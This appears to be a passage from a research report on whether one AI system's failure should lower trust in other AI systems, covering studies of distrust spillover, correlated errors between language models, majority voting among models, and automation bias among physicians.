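The double standard also applies only to how much opinions changed. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants expected less wrongdoing from AIs (3.61) than from humans (4.15), and they judged the AI version of Ezal less harshly (5.17) than the human version (5.58). Similarly, in *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong found in an experiment with 250 people that errors by humans provoked stronger negative emotions than errors by AI, whether or not the errors were serious. An AI's failure can therefore harm opinions of other AIs more than a person's failure harms opinions of other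 people, even though it provokes weaker negative emotions.

These results are more about morality than reliability. Participants read about deliberate sabotage, which is different from a mistake such as misreading an X-ray, and an AI that people consider honest may still be inaccurate.

### Why distrust spreads

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. In all four of its experiments, which used different settings, people generalised more broadly from AI errors than from comparable human errors. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. This fits the experiments by Reich and colleagues, whose participants thought a psychologist was better at learning from mistakes than an algorithm. But the belief explains distrust of other systems only if people also assume that those systems began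 with the same fault. An algorithm that can't learn may well repeat its own error, but that doesn't mean a different algorithm will make it.

In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) had participants use several algorithms for unrelated prediction tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made participants less willing to use the others. The proposed mechanism is human-AI collective efficacy, roughly a person's belief that people and AI can achieve good results together. Someone whose navigation app fails might conclude that working with AI is not worth the trouble and decline an AI meal planner, without supposing that the two share a fault.

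Another possible explanation is that people have little experience of AI. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have stable moral expectations of AIs, as they do of humans. The Beta-Binomial model described earlier shows how this could produce a double standard. Suppose someone expects 20% of a group to behave badly, then hears of one member who did. If that belief carries as much weight as ten observed cases, the estimate rises to 3 out of 11, or 27%. If it carries as much weight as 1,000 cases, the estimate rises to 201 out of 1,001, which is still about 20%. Someone with little experience of AIs and much more of humans would therefore change their mind about AIs and not about humans, even if they reasoned the same way about both. This could also explain why distrust did spread to human assistants, since most people have known very few.

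The table sets out what each explanation implies.

| Explanation | What people conclude from one failure | Where distrust should spread | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived sameness | Other systems have the same fault | To systems that seem similar | Showing how systems differ |
| Inability to learn | AI will keep making this mistake | To systems that people think can't improve | Showing that systems correct their errors |
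| Collective efficacy | People and AI don't work well together | To any AI, even for unrelated tasks | Working successfully with another AI |
| Little experience | AI fails more often than they thought | To any group they know little about | Seeing many systems at work |

Perceived sameness is the best-supported explanation, because telling people that algorithms differ removed most of the gap. It explains less well why distrust would spread to unrelated algorithms. Lack of experience fits less well with the finding that technology workers generalised as much as everyone else, although people can know a lot about computing without having seen many benefit systems at work.

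More than one of these explanations may be right. To separate them, a researcher could tell one group that the next algorithm comes from a different supplier, tell another that its makers correct its errors, and tell a third nothing. If only the first message reduced distrust, the better explanation would be that people assume algorithms are alike. If only the second did, it would be that people assume algorithms can't learn from their errors.

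### From one named product to another

Nearly all these experiments refer to "an algorithm" or "an AI" without naming its maker. Real users often know which product failed and have used a different one themselves. For example, someone who uses ChatGPT every day might read that Gemini has given dangerous medical advice. Their knowledge and experience might protect their trust in ChatGPT, or the story might lower it anyway.

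Longoni and colleagues came closest to testing whether the failure of one company's AI lowers trust in another's. In their study, 299 people read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits. Participants rated the chance of another algorithm failing at 5.14, another person at 4.46 and another brand at 4.21. The researchers conclude that algorithmic failures spread more than brand failures. But participants thought that people had made most of the brand's decisions (an average of 5.97 on a scale where 7 meant "made by people"). The brand result therefore shows how a company's failure spreads when people blame its staff. No group read that one company's AI had failed and then judged another company's AI.

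Surveys about self-driving cars provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. In late 2017, AAA, the American motoring organisation, found that 63% of US drivers would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. By May, the share of drivers who would be too afraid had risen to 73%, according to F&I and Showroom's *AAA: Crashes Shake Faith in Driverless Vehicles* (2018). The timing suggests that the crashes that spring made people more afraid of self-driving cars in general, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the influence of other events.

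In a poll from the same period, the car-shopping company Autolist asked 1,326 consumers which company they trusted most for self-driving technology. CleanTechnica's *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech?* (2018) reports that Tesla came first, even though the poll followed a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. This result doesn't contradict the other survey, because trust in every company could fall without changing their ranking.

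Such a fall can still lead to bad decisions. If a doctor had well-calibrated trust in tools A and B from the opening example, and news about another product lowered trust in each by ten percentage points, the doctor would still know which was better. But trust in A would drop from 95% to 85%. If the doctor's threshold for accepting output without checking it was between those figures, the doctor would now check A's output unnecessarily.

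Research on cars shows that distrust can spread from one brand to others and affect what people buy. *Firms and Collective Reputation*, a study of the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, estimates that the scandal reduced US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart cars by about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. The main cause was damage to the reputation of German car makers. Some buyers also turned away from diesel, while others switched from Volkswagen to its German rivals, offsetting part of the loss. Similarity between products seems to matter too. The American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* summarises research on vehicle recalls in which negative talk about a recalled car spread to other brands that resembled it.

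If AI products follow the same pattern, a scandal at one company would lower trust in all its rivals but also send them some of that company's customers. A chatbot could therefore gain users after a competitor's failure even as those users trusted it less than before, and sales figures alone would not show the loss of trust. The Volkswagen case also shows that distrust may spread between companies that share a trait with little technical meaning, in that case the country where they are based.

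Advice to managers already assumes that distrust will spread from one company to others. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing Spillover Crises in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that a crisis caused by one organisation's use of generative AI can harm others in the same sector, and an article in Harvard Business Review (2025) warns that a single failure can reduce trust in other systems. Both claims are plausible, but neither source tests them with an experiment. To test this, a researcher would need to show people a failure by one named product and measure their trust in several others, including one built on the same model. A comparison group would rate the same products without reading about any failure.

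It is even less clear whether one AI's good performance raises trust in other AIs. Manoli and colleagues' scenarios included no morally good act by an AI, and Longoni and colleagues studied only failures. In research on people, a good experience with one member of an unfamiliar group often improves opinions of the whole group, so something similar could happen with AI. This effect would probably be weaker than the effect of a failure. Someone who expects AI to be right 80% of the time learns more from an error than from a correct answer, and a benefit system that calculates everyone's payments correctly is unlikely to be in the news.

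### Effects on public agencies

People usually can't choose whether an official or an algorithm decides their claim for benefits, but they can choose whether to claim. Longoni and colleagues therefore asked participants in three experiments how likely they would be to apply if they needed the service, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). In all three, participants who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply than those who had read about a person's failure. The averages were 3.15 versus 2.63 for disability benefits, 3.97 versus 2.93 for aid to poor families, and 4.36 versus 3.56 for help with a consumer complaint. A family that doesn't apply for this reason could lose money it is entitled to, although the experiments measured only stated intentions.

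Distrust carried over from the first algorithm explains only part of this reluctance. In the three experiments, people's expectation that the second algorithm would make mistakes accounted for 24% to 30% of the difference. Much of the rest may come from people who don't want an algorithm to decide their case, however accurate it is.

The same is true of trust in the agency itself. In one study, 200 people read that a police department in Pennsylvania had used either an algorithm or a person to monitor and prevent child abuse, and that the effort had gone wrong. They then rated how much they would trust Rhode Island's police if the police there used an algorithm or a person for such work. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 with an algorithm and 4.02 with a person. This 1.5-point difference is one of the largest in the series, but the expectation of another failure accounted for only about a quarter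 of it.

Human oversight appeared to keep one algorithm's failure from lowering trust in another. After reading about a failed algorithm in Michigan, participants rated the chance of errors in Ohio at 5.39 if an algorithm would make the final decision, but at 4.30 if the algorithm would assist a person who made it. The second rating was about the same as for a person working alone after a human failure (4.60). Longoni and colleagues conclude that oversight eliminates the transfer of distrust. A simpler interpretation is that participants distrusted the Ohio algorithm just as much but expected the person to catch its mistakes. In that case, their confidence would be justified only if reviewers do catch them.

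Distrust can also pass from institutions to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes research in Taiwan that found lower trust in AI among people with little trust in government and business. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because some people are wary of everything. Still, people could trust the same product more in one hospital than in another because of the hospitals' reputations.

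### Doctors and technicians who use AI

An AI system can also change how people see the professional who consults it. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot presented as a human doctor. Using a chatbot let the researchers give everyone a similar session. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

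When CareBot agreed with Dr. Alex, participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they thought the medical question was more uncertain and the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like. Disagreement raised uncertainty most among people who believed machines are more accurate and objective than humans, so patients who think highly of AI in general may be the quickest to doubt a doctor whom one AI contradicts.

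The experiment tested disagreement rather than failure. Participants could not tell whether Dr. Alex or CareBot was right, and they had no history with either. A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years might react differently.

The researchers suggest ways for doctors to limit the loss of trust when an AI disagrees with them. S. Shyam Sundar recommends explaining why the AI might disagree, for example because its data came mostly from white Western people and the patient is not one. This gives the patient a reason to trust one opinion over the other. Cheng Chen, the study's first author, suggests saying that the tool has highlighted a few points worth exploring. This is gentler but could leave the patient unaware that the AI reached a different conclusion. If the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the doctor, the patient should trust the doctor's recommendation somewhat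 less, and softening the message would make the patient's trust less accurate.

When a professional working with an AI fails, trust in the AI may not drop in the same way. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a technician who worked with AI support and either succeeded or failed. Failure lowered all three measures of trust in the technician, but it had no statistically significant effect on trust in the AI or in the two as a team. With roughly 110 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Participants may also have held the technician responsible for the result, whatever the AI had contributed.

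## Whether failures are shared between AI systems

How much one AI's failure should lower trust in other AIs depends on how often different systems fail for the same reasons and how much a single failure reveals about those reasons.

### The argument for generalising

Someone who trusts system B less because system A failed is relying on an argument like this:

1. A failed.
2. Something about A caused the failure.
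3. B probably has the same fault.
4. Therefore, B deserves less trust.

A claim that an AI system failed can be mistaken. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on expert-reviewed questions. Fourteen of the models got one tax question wrong, but the question was flawed because one of its answer options read "thirty percent (10%)".

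Many AI systems are inconsistent between runs, so a failure may also have no lasting cause. A single failure of that sort is weak evidence about system A and weaker evidence about system B.

The argument's strength depends mostly on whether B has the same fault. Some faults are confined to one product. In the Princeton tests, every Excel task failed because a software component was missing, which is no reason to doubt a product with different software. Others are widespread. Only one of the 15 models in Manrique and colleagues' study correctly answered a question about a 2024 court ruling, probably because the ruling came too late for their training data. Any other model with equally old data would have the same gap unless it could look the ruling up.

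The conclusion also leaves open how much less trust B deserves, and whether the difference should change what a user does.

### How far trust in B should fall

Suppose one AI system in five is faulty and makes errors in 30% of cases, while the rest are sound and make errors in 5%. If 100 such systems each handle one case, the 20 faulty systems will make 6 errors on average and the 80 sound ones will make 4. So if system A makes an error, the chance that it is faulty rises from 20% to 6 in 10, or 60%.

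Now let s be the probability that A and B share their status, so that B is faulty if A is and sound if A is. Otherwise B's status has nothing to do with A's, and its chance of being faulty stays at 20%. Then

chance that B is faulty = s × 60% + (1 − s) × 20%.

| Probability of shared status (s) | Chance that B is faulty | B's expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 15% |
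| 1 | 60% | 20% |

Before A's error, both systems had an expected error rate of 10%. The error raises A's expected rate by 10 points, to 20%, and B's by s times as much, where s is the degree to which the two systems share the cause of the failure. Trust in B should therefore not fall at all if they share nothing, and should fall as much as trust in A if they share everything.

Even a partial loss of trust can change whether a user should check B's output. If missing an error is eight times as bad as having to do a check, accepting the output unchecked makes sense only when B is right more than 87.5% of the time. A user who puts s at 0 expects B to be right 90% of the time and can accept its output, but one who puts s at 0.5 expects 85% and should check it.

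A correct answer from A should raise trust in B by the same rule, but by less than an error would lower it. A correct answer reduces the chance that A is faulty from 20% to about 16%. If s is 1, B's expected error rate then falls from 10% to 8.9%, whereas an error from A would raise it by 10 points.

Direct experience of B should greatly reduce the effect of news about A. Suppose a user has checked ten of B's answers and all were right. B's expected error rate is then 5.3%, and an error by A raises it only to 6.7%, even if s is 1. Someone who has verified many of ChatGPT's answers has little reason to trust it less after reading about a failure by Gemini.

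The model's main weakness is that it treats a fault as affecting the whole system, when real faults usually affect only some tasks. The value of s also depends on the cause of the fault, not just the pair of systems. For two products built on the same AI model, s is high for gaps in the AI model's knowledge and low for bugs in the software around it.

### Equal reliability and shared errors

Two systems can be equally reliable without making the same mistakes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give the example of two medical models that are both 90% accurate. One fails exactly where doctors fail, while the other catches cases that doctors miss. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same person.

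The probability s in the model above concerns overall reliability. The value of a second opinion depends instead on whether errors fall on the same cases. For two systems with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

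If two systems are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in 1% + 0.6 × 9%, or 6.4%, of cases. The 1% is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from correlation.

The table below applies the formula to two systems that are each wrong 10% of the time. Its last column assumes yes-or-no questions, on which two wrong systems must give the same answer.

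| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | B wrong when A is wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

A doctor who consults only A faces a 10% chance of error. If B agrees and the errors are independent, that chance falls to 1.2%. With a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 6.9%, so B's agreement removes less than a third of the risk. B's own error rate is 10% in every row, so the correlation makes B less useful for checking A but no less reliable when used alone.

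Correlation between errors matters more as systems improve. If two systems are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.6, both will be wrong in about 60. In high-stakes work, where people use a second check to make errors very rare, assuming independence can therefore understate the risk by a factor of about 60.

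Even a small correlation between errors can matter. Amoei and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which a doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases, a model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71%. The correlation works out to 0.10, which roughly doubles the number of cases both get wrong.

A very different system is not always a better check, because it may also be less accurate. Suppose a doctor replaces B, which has 10% errors and a correlation of 0.6 with A, with system C, which has 25% errors and a correlation of 0.3. A and C would both be wrong in 6.4% of cases, the same as A and B, and C would raise many more false objections.

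Gorbett and colleagues found a similar trade-off in practice. They had 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity as well as their answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors in the internal readings from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the internal activity, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

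### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, analysed two sets of published multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models in the smaller set were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In the larger set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

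The gap between 60% and 33% is partly due to the questions. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of all errors and the other two attract 15% each. If two models erred independently, their wrong answers would then match about 54% of the time. The gap therefore exaggerates how much the models have in common beyond a tendency to choose the same wrong option. Shared errors still mislead a user who takes agreement as reassurance, whatever their cause.

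Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A user who replaces a weak assistant with two of the best ones may therefore see fewer errors, but the two assistants may share more of the errors that remain.

Manrique and colleagues found that when models got one of 305 multiple-choice law questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is higher than Kim and colleagues' 60%, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the 87% describes groups of failing models rather than pairs.

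The same tests show that models with similar errors can still differ greatly in reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and Command R only 57.7%. Even if Command R missed every question that Gemini missed, Gemini would have been wrong on only 22% of the questions Command R got wrong. A weak model's failure on a question is therefore limited evidence that a strong model will fail on it too. A strong model's failure is more worrying because weaker models will often fail on the same question.

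Forecasting errors are also correlated across AI systems. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77 and barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

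The 0.77 is probably too high as a measure of shared faults. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast probability. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, because they would miss by the same amount on every event. Some of the correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted with confidence. The three models are also old.

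Several studies have tested whether switching to another company's model makes errors more independent, and most suggest that it helps only a little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a slightly higher error correlation between models from the same family (about 0.44) than between models from different families (0.39). The three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 64 stock-market scenarios. The models' general ability predicted how closely their behaviour matched, but sharing a provider had no statistically significant effect. With only 21 pairs of models, the study could have missed a modest effect of provider.

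Manrique and colleagues also found that models grouped by ability rather than by company, but their measure counted all matching answers, including correct ones. Two models that are each 90% accurate must both be right on at least 80% of questions, so strong models would group together even if their errors had nothing in common. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that strong models err alike, because they counted matches only when both models were wrong.

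### Agreement between AIs as evidence

When several AIs give the same answer, the number of AIs is a poor guide to how much confidence the answer deserves. Kohli measured this with nine models that judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes:

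effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation).

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, hardly more than the best single judge (71.8%), and on two other sets of items the best judge clearly beat the majority. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

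Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. Some "errors" may therefore be defensible readings that the models shared. But even on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine judges had only 2.7 effective votes. Simulated panels of human annotators had 4.0 to 5.8.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly gives even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments in which students asked models the same questions 50 times each. In about three-quarters of the results on graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched, but the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate.

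Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of cases, compared with an expected 27% to 38%. Each comparison covered only 12 to 15 questions, and the result for the strongest Claude model was not statistically significant, so this only weakly suggests that models from different companies share confident errors.

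Gorbett and colleagues devised a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave two models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The method can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the same false claim and reject its opposite. This case is more dangerous for a user, because the answers look exactly like agreement on the truth.

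A person may be less likely than a second AI to repeat an AI's errors. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared five models with doctors on 2,133 written medical cases. When a model's list of five diagnoses left out the correct one, an individual doctor named it 30% to 38% of the time, although most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor. Amoei and colleagues note that, in these data, the models' errors were more similar to one another than to the doctors' errors.

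Combining models also helped in Zöller and colleagues' tests, where five models together were more likely than any one of them to include the correct diagnosis in a list of five. This is consistent with Kohli's result because the tasks differed. A list can include a correct diagnosis that only one or two models proposed, while a majority vote discards it. Zöller and colleagues also gave more weight to the more accurate models. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, and the errors of newer ones may overlap more or less.

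A majority vote can also help someone who doesn't know which system is best. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, because the vote of all 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%. But the average model scored about 75%, so a lawyer choosing a model at random would have done much better, on average, by following the vote.

### Cases that defeat every system

Correlations between pairs of systems can understate how often a whole group fails. Suppose 5% of cases are so hard that every system gets them wrong, and on the rest each system errs independently about 5% of the time. Each system is then wrong in 10% of cases, any two are both wrong in 5.3%, and any ten are all wrong in 5.0%. Consulting a second system nearly halves the risk that every system consulted is wrong, but consulting eight more barely reduces it further.

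*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) defines the co-failure rate as the share of cases on which every system fails. Any method that chooses among the systems' answers, including a majority vote, must be wrong in those cases. If the co-failure rate is 5%, the method's accuracy can be at most 95%.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, which is roughly 2.5 times the rate of about 2.1% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Because 17 is a small count, the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen also tested 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, and all 18 failed on the same five.

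The form of the question had a large effect on whether every model failed. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then put 79 of these questions to models without the answer options, and there were 10 that no model got right. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right answer by luck.

The same problem affects Manrique and colleagues' finding that, for 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of their 15 models was right. If fifteen people who knew no law guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore poor evidence that the models collectively know the law, and a lawyer would still have to work out which model to believe. Real legal questions rarely come with options, so cases in which every AI is wrong are probably more common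 in practice.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that programmers had written independently from the same specification, and found that the programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

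The extra programs still reduced failures, even though some failures were shared. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. Average failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups had no failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a less favourable result from Nogueira and colleagues, who tested code from twelve models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs delivered less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, so a user who assumed independence would have overestimated the benefit.

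### How failures pass from one system to another

Two unconnected systems can both fail on a case because it is hard. Failures can also pass from one system to another in at least three ways, each with different consequences for trust.

When two products use the same model, a gap in that model's knowledge affects both. Related models from one supplier can also share errors. Kim and colleagues found this in two of Meta's Llama models, one that handles images and text and one that handles only text. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as one would expect if the first was built on the second. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

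Users can't always see such a connection. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A hospital that bought products based on them could not have predicted the overlap from the names.

Overlap can also harm people who never use AI. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Random ranking is a harsh comparison, because some applicants may have been unsuitable and any competent employer would have rejected them. But an applicant whom the models wrongly ranked low would have struggled to get an interview by applying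 elsewhere.

**Training on another model's output.** A company can train a new model to imitate an existing one's answers, which is often cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model. If the original's answers contain a mistake, the new model may learn it, and correcting the original later would not correct the copy. The mistake could therefore spread to a product with a different name and supplier, and persist there after the original model is retired.

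Models can also inherit errors from the same human writing. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters were already too optimistic or pessimistic about roughly the same topics as the models. This fits the idea that the models learned human biases from their training text. But the comparison covered only five topics and just missed statistical significance, and Spiro did not test the cause.

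An error can pass from one AI system to another when the second uses the first's output as its input. Suppose system A summarises a patient's record and system B recommends a drug from the summary. If A leaves out an allergy, B may recommend a dangerous drug even though its reasoning is sound. If A errs in 10% of summaries, each of those errors makes B's recommendation wrong, and B errs in 5% of the remaining cases, then 14.5% of the recommendations will be wrong. Replacing B would help little because A's errors would remain, but letting B read the original record would remove them.

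A second opinion can also lose its independence if the person or system giving it has seen the first. Amoei and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which a model gave its diagnoses either before or after seeing a doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model gave all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. The trial involved a doctor and an AI, but a model that reads another AI's diagnosis first might also copy it. If so, a hospital that measured the two systems' errors separately would underestimate how often they fail together.

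An outside source can mislead many AI systems at once. Ross and colleagues simulated a stock market in which some or all of the traders were copies of one AI model. With neutral commentary, the AI traders always traded in the direction that moved the price towards the stock's true value. The researchers then gave every trader false commentary claiming that the stock was worth 25–30% less than the displayed estimate of its value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 54%. When AI models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Because the commentary was extreme and unanimous, the experiment shows that a shared source can cause widespread errors, but not how often this happens. It also shows that similarity between systems is harmless, and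 can even be useful, when the shared information is correct.

### When distrust should spread

Distrust should follow the cause of a failure. The table gives common causes and the systems that each one gives reason to doubt.

| What went wrong in A | What deserves less trust |
|---|---|
| The model has a fact wrong | Products on the same model, and to a lesser degree other models, on similar questions |
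| A used an outdated document | Any system that uses the same document |
| The software around the model broke | Products with the same software |
| The case was ambiguous or unusually hard | Every system on similar cases |
| A gave a wrong answer once but is usually right on the same question | A slightly, and other systems hardly at all |

News reports about an AI failure often leave out its cause, so users have to estimate how likely another system is to share it. It helps to know whether the two systems have the same model, supplier or sources and do the same kind of task. The participants who became less worried about a second benefits algorithm when they read that it came from a different contractor had a sensible reason. A chatbot inventing a court case is a poor reason to stop using a navigation app, since the two have little in common beyond the label "AI".

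The evidence on shared errors gives users more reason to distrust agreement between AI systems than to distrust the systems themselves. Chatbots from different companies often make the same mistakes on the same questions, so a user should be slow to treat one chatbot's answer as confirmation of another's. This evidence doesn't imply that a chatbot with a good record becomes less reliable when a competitor fails. The models in Manrique and colleagues' tests varied in accuracy by 33 percentage points despite their shared errors.

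The doctor from the opening example therefore has little reason to doubt tool B's answers about drugs after tool A misses a fracture, because the tools do different work and probably fail for different reasons. If the hospital bought a second fracture tool to check A and both used the same model, the doctor could reasonably trust the new tool as much as A when using it alone, but its agreement with A would add very little evidence that A was right.

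## Misplaced trust in medicine and other high-stakes work

Experiments with doctors and nurses have found plenty of both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. Most tested a single AI system, so they show how well professionals judge individual pieces of advice but reveal very little about how well professionals tell a reliable product from an unreliable one.

### What counts as automation bias

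Automation bias is undue deference to automated recommendations. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in software that advises doctors, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, distinguish two errors it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction although better information contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem the system failed to point out.

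Accepting wrong advice is not always a sign of bias. Suppose an AI system recommends a drug and the doctor prescribes it.

| What happened | Over-reliance? | Automation bias? |
|---|---|---|
| The drug was wrong for a reason nobody could have known | Yes | No |
| The patient's allergy to the drug was on the same screen | Yes | Yes |
| The allergy was in an old file that the doctor didn't open | Yes | Only if opening it was worth the effort |
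| The drug was right, but the doctor never checks for allergies | No | Yes |

Under the decision rule from the start of this report, the doctor can reasonably rely on the system without opening the old file if the system is reliable enough and an error would do little enough harm. An allergic reaction can do great harm, so a doctor should usually open the file.

To demonstrate automation bias, an experiment has to give participants evidence against the advice and show that they would have done better without it. Many experiments instead compare people who got wrong advice with people who got right advice. The difference between those groups combines the harm from wrong advice, which can lead people to abandon a correct answer, with the benefit of right advice.

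Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, measured the effects of correct and misleading AI explanations separately in a trial with 111 novice medical students, some of whom saw no AI explanation. Misleading explanations made students significantly less accurate than those who saw none, while correct explanations did not significantly help. Experienced doctors might respond differently.

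### Doctors who had the contrary evidence in front of them

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice that an AI system was wrong if they could see their patients' outcomes. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians saw each patient's label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately found out whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

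In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not, whatever their label. The correct rating was 50, the difference between those rates. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
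|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The mistake in the first experiment is partly understandable, because the physicians' choices made the labels look accurate. They gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 19 of those 30 would have recovered on average, compared with about 14 of the others. To see that the labels meant nothing, a physician had to compare only the patients who had taken the drug. The physicians also withheld the drug from only about three "high sensitivity" patients each, so they had little evidence of how those patients would do untreated.

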